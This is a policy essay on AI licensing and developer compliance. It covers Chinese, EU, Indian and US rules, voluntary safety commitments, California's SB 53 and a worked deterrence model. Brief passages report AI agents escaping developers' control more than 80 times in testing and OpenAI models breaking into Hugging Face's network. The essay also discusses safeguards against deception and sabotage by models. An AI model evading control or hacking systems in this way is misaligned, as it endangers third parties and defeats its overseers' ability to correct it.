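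Withdrawal seems rarer. In July 2026, as new rules on humanlike AI companions were about to take effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom humanlike agents. The government had published those rules, so this withdrawal is evidence of how developers respond to strict published rules, not to conditions beyond them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, but their own policies would keep them out whatever the filing required.

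### The European Union: a voluntary code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers can release general-purpose models without a licence or other prior approval. Since August 2025 they have had to document these models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose this risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves open much of how developers should meet these duties. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

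Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

Outside evaluation is a plausible example of what he meant. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations. The code commits its signatories to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Defenders of the code can reply that the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which by 2025 included outside testing. The copyright chapter raises the same difficulty, because the Act requires a policy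 while the code adds practical steps to stop a model from producing infringing material. Meta's complaint therefore has some basis in the texts, although a regulator that could never say more than the statute would give little help to anyone trying to follow it.

A company can refuse the code and stay on the market, so even on Meta's reading the code is not strictly an extra condition. It comes closer to being one if refusing puts the company at a disadvantage. The EU has said that developers who don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

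Few large developers followed Meta. OpenAI had already said it would sign, while Google and Anthropic had not said whether they would, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Both later signed, as did Amazon and Microsoft. The French developer Mistral also signed, although it and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, a request the European Commission declined.

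Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. The Commission replied that xAI would have to show by other adequate means that it met its transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter demands the most work, so xAI was apparently less worried about effort than about what the copyright chapter might expose it to.

For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that fell short. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act the Commission must take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may now reduce what a developer has to pay. Developers have until August 2027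 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line, so the fines matter first for newer models.

Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence of whether it complies, because it has the same legal duties as the signatories for any model it offers in Europe, and a signature is only a promise. To find out, the Commission would have to compare what Meta does with what the signatories do.

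### India: permission for two weeks

India had no law on AI models in early 2024. Online platforms were subject to the Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules, which shield a platform from liability for what its users post if it takes certain precautions. Neither required permission to release a model.

In late February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot angered Indian ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were still being tested or otherwise unreliable. Platforms also had to label such models as unreliable and report to the ministry within 15 days. The ministry gave no procedure for applying and no test of reliability. Every language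 model of the time made things up, so the advisory could have covered all of them.

Start-up founders and investors objected loudly in public. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said that the permission requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups. He also described the advisory as advice, which left its legal force unclear. On 15 March, the day before the first reports were due, the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labels.

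The requirement didn't last long enough to show whether developers would have applied, delayed or left. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election that month, but it had announced limits on election questions the previous December, before the advisory existed, so the advisory can't explain much of Google's decision.

### US chip exports: a share of the revenue

Under the U.S. Code (2023), the government may not charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. From 9 April 2025, Nvidia needed such a licence to sell the H20 to China, a chip it had designed for that market to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month, and a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

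In August the government granted some licences, and officials said that they expected 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring this. The demand was late, informal and addressed only to Nvidia and its rival AMD. It was also unrelated to security, since giving the government a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. If the licence depends on a promise to pay, the payment looks hard to distinguish from a fee for considering an application, although officials could argue that a share of later sales is different.

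Nvidia accepted the licences but maintained that it owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. In a company filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said it had so far shipped nothing under the licences. H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025), so the government's full 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

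President Trump asked for more in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers with a 25 per cent fee. This time the government wrote most of the terms down. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January. An applicant must certify, among other things, that:

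- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

The rule does not mention a share of revenue, but only exports from the United States qualify. Exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so it must bring them into the United States before sending them to China. A presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on such imports from the same day, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). The government therefore collects 25 per cent at the border instead of charging a fee for the licence. The tariff has as little to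 do with security as the 15 per cent did, but it is public, and an exporter can work out the cost before applying.

Sales began slowly. In December Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025), but Beijing had not yet approved any purchases. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, about half of what the H20 alone brought in during early 2025. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

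Chinese policy explains the weak sales better than the American charges do. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Those chips had presumably already met Washington's conditions. Chinese demand was also strong enough to absorb a 25 per cent charge. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. The explanation is less certain for the H20 because there is no similar price evidence, but Beijing had also discouraged purchases of that chip and alleged that some units contained backdoors.

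Kress gave no reason for the November halt, which has several possible causes. The US government had announced tighter chip export rules the day before, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued hardest for sales to China, had lost his job the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The tariff may have made a troublesome business slightly less worthwhile, but nothing suggests that it was decisive.

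Beijing also set conditions on access to H200 chips. In December 2025 officials considered making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited quantities to train models, but that Beijing wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running the models. If that is right, these developers needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to get H200s, and Beijing, at least, was giving its terms in private meetings.

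### Which demands companies accepted

| Case | Demand | Kind of extra condition | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, model filing | Satisfy officials' own questions | Late and informal, where it goes beyond the published standard | Applied in growing numbers and changed their models' answers |
| EU, code of practice | Measures that Meta considers beyond the Act | None in the strict sense, since signing is voluntary | Most large developers signed, xAI signed one chapter, Meta refused |
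| India, March 2024 | Get permission before releasing untested models | Late for models already in use | Objected until the ministry dropped it |
| US, H20 chips | Pay 15% of revenue | Late, informal, unrelated to security, limited to two companies | Nvidia took the licences but would not pay without a regulation |
| US, H200 chips | Pay a 25% tariff | A published charge, but unrelated to security | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, then stopped |

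The kind of condition did not reliably predict how companies responded. Chinese and American officials both made late, informal demands. Chinese developers changed their models, while Nvidia asked to see a regulation. The difference probably comes from the consequences of refusing. A Chinese developer without a filing can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public at home. Nvidia already had its licences, no rule obliged it to pay, and it could cite a statute against fees. Anthropic faced a formal order and the threat of criminal penalties in June 2026, and it complied within hours.

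Companies also resisted more openly where the demand was public. Meta, Nvidia and India's start-ups made their case to the press or to investors. The Hangzhou employee spoke anonymously, and private objections to private demands go unrecorded, so the public record probably understates resistance in China.

None of these cases shows a developer leaving a market mainly because of an extra condition. The clearest avoidance is by chip buyers. CNA reported that Chinese companies turned to intermediaries and indirect routes when authorised supply was short. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with American export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

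## Do AI developers keep commitments that no licence enforces?

AI developers make many safety promises that no government can enforce. They told the Biden White House that they would test their models and protect the weights from theft, and several have published policies on when they would withhold a model. Their record on these promises is the baseline for judging a licence condition, which helps only if developers do more under it than they would have done anyway. They have tended to keep the promises that required little of them and were easy for outsiders to see, and have sometimes rewritten more demanding ones before they had to be met.

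### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack the companies' models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

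In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

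The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. A licensing regime for frontier AI would mostly cover Forum members, so its baseline is higher than the overall average.

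Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises them. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

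A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the scores measure only how much the public could confirm. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than the scores suggest. The scores also don't show whether signing the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same without signing.

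### Anthropic's promise to pause

The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

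Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic also turned some of its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing model weights. The company kept its existing protections, including classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

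Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its researchers had found that tests could show a model was close to a threshold without settling whether the model had passed it. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company has a reason not to admit reaching a threshold if doing so triggers a costly pause.

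Events earlier that month lend this last argument some support. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in its public log of policy changes that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the duty to write the case. The timing looks bad, but by then Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

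Anthropic set a smaller precedent in May 2025, the month it first brought its third level of safeguards into force, by narrowing the security standard for that level. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, thought that version 3.0's removal of the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they were less worried than others about losing the pause, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower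 its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. That seems right, but if a company that takes these risks seriously can't bind itself to its most demanding promise while rivals are free to ignore it, other companies probably can't either. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case was adequate. This would be a licensing system if the third parties had the power to refuse approval.

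In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how keeping more or different data could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, though the first goal was only to launch the projects. Anthropic sets the goals and grades itself on them. It is required to get outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, although since late April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

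### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had already reserved a similar right to do less if their competitors did less. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

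The two frameworks have also diverged on which risks to cover. In its April revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracks and chose to address it through its rules for users. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. A developer that writes its own framework can add or drop risks, and neither change broke a promise in force at the time.

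### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. This requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

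Under SB 53, the developer chooses what goes into its framework and can change it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore delete a promise to pause and still comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the law may not cover every promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Compliance checks are also weak. Legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* argued at the time that detecting violations would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

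The first public accusation came within weeks, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

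The dispute depends on one passage in the framework, which OpenAI itself called ambiguous. A company that writes its own rule also gets to interpret it first, and OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, it is uncertain whether the company complied, because it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

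OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its models broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California for a stricter law. It wanted the state to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that the proposal could create a "moat" around established firms, but thought the protections might also be necessary.

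### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, so the case should not count as enforcement of that law.

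California's lawsuit against OpenAI bears on voluntary promises because Attorney General Bonta calls the company's public statements about safety and security deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for a promise it was free not to make. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the detailed reports it had published since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

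The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Bonta is also asking for an order to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, which are much more serious threats to the company. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit had already brought its own suit over the attack on 29 September.

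### The White House accord of September 2026

On the day of the nonprofit's suit, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. It sets out four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour, with controls to stop it from hacking other systems;
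- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also names no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can apparently choose its own examiner, and the companies will work out standards among themselves.

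Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the boards is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

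By early December, the companies had signed the accord and agreed a timetable. They had only promised the rest, though some may already have had parts of the system in place. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether a company has announced a process or hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn whether the controls work, because none of the reported dates is for completing an audit or publishing its results.

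The companies do have a reason to meet the January deadlines, because missing them would strengthen the case for compulsory ones just as the federal task force on AI is due to make its recommendations. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in October that the government wanted to be seen as "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. It has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due on about 1 February, the day after the accord's last deadline.

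### Cost, visibility, deadlines and checking

The table compares six commitments whose outcomes are at least partly known. The cost ratings are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Cost to the company | Could outsiders spot a breach? | Deadline or trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories, 2023: report what models can do | Low | Yes | New models | All 16 did |
| All signatories, 2023: protect model weights | High | Hardly | None | 11 of 16 showed no evidence |
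| Anthropic: report on sabotage risk | Moderate | Yes | Any model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | Published for Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic: repeat safety tests | Moderate | Only if the company says so | Every three months | Three days late once, then changed to six months |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Very high | Partly | Capability threshold | Dropped before it applied |
| OpenAI: special safeguards for high-risk models | Unclear | Partly | "High" cyber rating | Disputed |

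Whether a company keeps a commitment seems to depend mostly on how much it would lose by doing so. The companies did what was inexpensive or good for business, and Anthropic abandoned the promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors. A licence condition that required developers to report their models' capabilities would appear to change their behaviour, but all 16 companies already did this. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 should be treated with similar caution, because some of them repeated existing work. A condition that made a developer protect its model weights against a foreign state would add far more, if the developer complied.

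The effect of visibility is harder to judge, because outsiders can only count the promises they can see a company keep. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score of zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Some of the apparent link between visible promises and kept promises must come from this limit on what outsiders can observe.

Deadlines make small failures easier to detect. Anthropic's own review in October 2024 found that it had missed a testing deadline by three days, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. If the policy had called only for "regular" testing, there would have been no missed deadline to report. But Anthropic also chose its own response, which was to double the interval between tests. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. A licence holder would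 have had to persuade the licensor to accept the longer interval.

Independent checks were too rare in these cases to show how much they would help. Anthropic has a third party review its main procedures once a year, but most of the evidence on all six commitments comes from the companies themselves. The Midas Project had to build its case against OpenAI from public documents, and even Bonta's count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI.

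## When does a developer gain by accepting and keeping an extra condition?

AI companies have mostly kept the voluntary promises that required little of them. A licence gives them a further reason to comply, because a developer that breaks a condition may lose the right to sell its model. A worked example shows when this risk is enough to make a developer comply, and why adding conditions can reduce compliance.

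### The set-up

A developer has trained an AI model and wants to sell it. Without a licence, the developer can still earn something, for example by selling abroad or using the model internally. The table defines the quantities. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the developer earns with a licence | 1,000 |
| W | What it earns without one | 300 |
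| C | Cost of meeting the stated criteria | 200 |
| X | Cost of meeting the extra condition | 150 |
| a | Chance, in the developer's eyes, that meeting the conditions will bring the licence | Varies |
| d | Chance that the licensor detects a breach | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the licensor revokes the licence after detecting a breach | 0.8 |
| F | Fine for breaching the extra condition, if it has its own penalty | 400 |

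The licence is worth V − W, or 700, to the developer. The licensor's assurance has strength a, and the licensor's threat has strength d × r.

### Whether to apply

Suppose first that the developer must pay all the costs before it learns whether it will get the licence. A company is roughly in this position when it has to finish a long safety evaluation before a regulator decides. If the licensor refuses, the developer is left with 300 minus what it spent. It gains by applying when 700a is at least the cost.

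Meeting the published criteria costs 200, so the developer applies if it estimates its chance of success at 0.29 or higher. The extra condition raises the cost to 350 and the necessary chance to 0.50. A developer that estimates its chance at 0.40 would therefore apply under the published criteria but not once the licensor adds the extra condition.

A licensor can impose a condition more easily if it does so late. If it reveals the condition only after the developer has spent the 200, the developer can't recover that money, so it compares only the remaining 150 with 700a and continues if a is at least 0.21. But this works only on a developer that didn't expect the condition. The next applicant will count the 150 from the start, and perhaps more, because it can't know what else the licensor will demand. The late demand also gives every developer a reason to lower its estimate of a.

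### Whether to comply

Other costs come after the licence is granted. A developer has to keep monitoring its users, guarding its weights and reporting incidents for as long as it holds the licence, and it can quietly stop doing these things. Suppose all the costs come after the grant and the developer already has its licence.

The licensor detects a breach half the time and revokes the licence in 80 per cent of the cases it detects. A developer in breach therefore has a 40 per cent chance of losing 700, an expected loss of 280. Complying with the stated criteria costs 200, so the developer complies.

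Now the licensor adds the extra condition and keeps the same penalty for any breach. Complying with everything costs the developer 350, while breaching everything still has an expected cost of 280. If the developer meets the stated criteria and breaches only the extra condition, it pays 200 and also risks its licence, which adds the same expected 280, for a total of 480. The developer therefore does best by breaching everything, including the stated criteria it met before the condition was added.

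| What the developer does | Stated criteria only | Extra condition, same penalty | Extra condition, own fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with everything | **200** | 350 | **350** |
| Breaches only the extra condition | – | 480 | 400 |
| Breaches only the stated criteria | – | 430 | 430 |
| Breaches everything | 280 | **280** | 480 |

(The figures are expected costs to the developer, with its cheapest choice in bold.)

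An offender weighs the expected punishment, which is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Someone who is going to offend anyway also considers how much worse the punishment gets for a larger offence. Economists call the deterrent effect of that increase marginal deterrence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler (1974) wrote that if a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that stands to lose its licence over a missing report has nothing further to lose by dropping its safety tests too.

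In the last column of the table, breaching the extra condition carries a fine of 400, and revocation applies only to breaches of the stated criteria. The licensor again detects a breach half the time, so the expected fine is 200, which is more than the 150 that the developer would save. Complying with everything is now the developer's cheapest choice, as it would be with any fine above 300. The fine is much smaller than the loss of a licence but works better here, because a developer that skips the extra condition can still keep its licence by meeting the stated criteria.

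There is some evidence that people respond to graduated penalties in this way. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) combined data on the sentences of US prison inmates with measures of enforcement across the states over 50 years. It found that steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes. AI companies are very different from prison inmates, but a company with a legal department is probably more likely to weigh the penalties before acting.

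In its June 2026 terms for Anthropic, the US government threatened the same penalty, renewed export controls, for breaking any commitment. Officials might well respond less harshly to a late report than to a concealed jailbreak, but the Commerce Department's warning, as Reuters described it, did not distinguish between them.

### How much depends on the numbers

In the example, with a 40 per cent chance of revocation, compliance collapses only when the licence is worth between 500 and 875 to the developer. Below 500, the developer breaches even the stated criteria. Above 875, it complies with everything, although there is only one penalty.

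A developer that can't sell without a license will therefore accept burdensome conditions to keep it. Anthropic was close to this position in June 2026, so its compliance is unsurprising. A developer with large unlicensed sales would give up the license much more readily.

The example also assumes that one inspection finds either all the breaches or none. Stigler pointed out that the chance of being caught at least once rises with the number of offences. If the licensor checked the two sets of requirements separately, and each check had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a breach, a developer that breached both would escape only a quarter of the time. Its expected loss would rise to 420, so it would instead comply with everything, which costs 350. Separate inspections can thus have much of the effect of a separate fine, although the licensor has to pay for them.

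An 80 per cent chance of revocation may be too high an estimate, and the developer keeps even the stated criteria only if it puts that chance at 57 per cent or more. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* (Atkinson) found that the vast majority of US government bodies that penalise organisations have policies of reducing penalties that would hurt employees, customers or the wider public. Officials do reduce them, and they often misjudge the company's financial health. Revoking the licence of an AI model with hundreds of millions of users would raise the same worry about harm to customers and the public. The US government was willing to cut users off when it suspended Fable 5, but it lifted the suspension after 18 days. A developer that expects a short suspension has much less than 700 at stake.

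The threat is also harder to maintain once developers start to breach. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a regulator needs few resources to maintain a threat against a firm that rarely offends, because it rarely has to punish. Against frequent violators, it must keep imposing penalties, which takes more resources. In the example, the licensor never has to revoke a licence while the developer complies with the stated criteria. If it added the extra condition under the same penalty, it would have to revoke 40 per cent of licences to carry out its threat. If it revoked fewer, r would fall and breaching would become even more attractive.

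In the arithmetic, a 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine equals a certain fine of $100, but people may not treat the two as equal. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of compliance with environmental rules, calls the evidence mixed on whether likely penalties deter better than large ones. It also allows that small financial incentives may crowd out the wish to do the right thing. This could matter at an AI company, where some engineers work on safety because they think the technology is dangerous. A small fine could do more harm than no fine if it led their managers to treat a breach as a normal business expense.

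### Threats and assurances

A threat gives people a reason to obey only if they expect obeying to spare them the punishment. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops.

Suppose the developer in the example could comply fully and still lose its licence, because an inspector makes a mistake or an official changes his mind. Each percentage point of that risk adds 7 to the expected cost of complying. If the chance of losing the licence after a breach stays at 40 per cent, the developer stops meeting even the stated criteria once the chance of losing it without a breach passes about 11 per cent. Stigler made the same point when he argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) cite a 1986 model by the economist Ivan Png in which, under some simplifying assumptions, wrongful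 punishment reduces deterrence as much as failing to punish the guilty. Commerce's warning to Anthropic had this weakness, because Anthropic could keep every commitment and still face new controls.

Giving the licensor more power strengthens its threats but can weaken its assurance that it will stop making demands once a developer complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) make this argument about disputes between states in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Opponents believe a powerful state's threats because it can easily carry them out, but they doubt its promise to stop because it can also easily return with another demand. Cebul et al. argue that such a state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving alone those who gave in before.

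They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatened to pressure US forces in the region if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger there, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

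Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 points, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese superiority also reduced resistance, because it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the assurance.

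The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a weak licensor would do better than a strong one. Cebul and colleagues note, however, that the typical respondent thought China had only an even chance of acting on its threat, so more power could still have made the threat much more believable. When a threat is already believable, more power might add little to it while still damaging the assurance. AI developers in the United States may face such a threat after June 2026. They also differ from the respondents, who were members of the public imagining a crisis. Developers are companies with lawyers and can sometimes sue the government, which could restrain even a powerful licensor.

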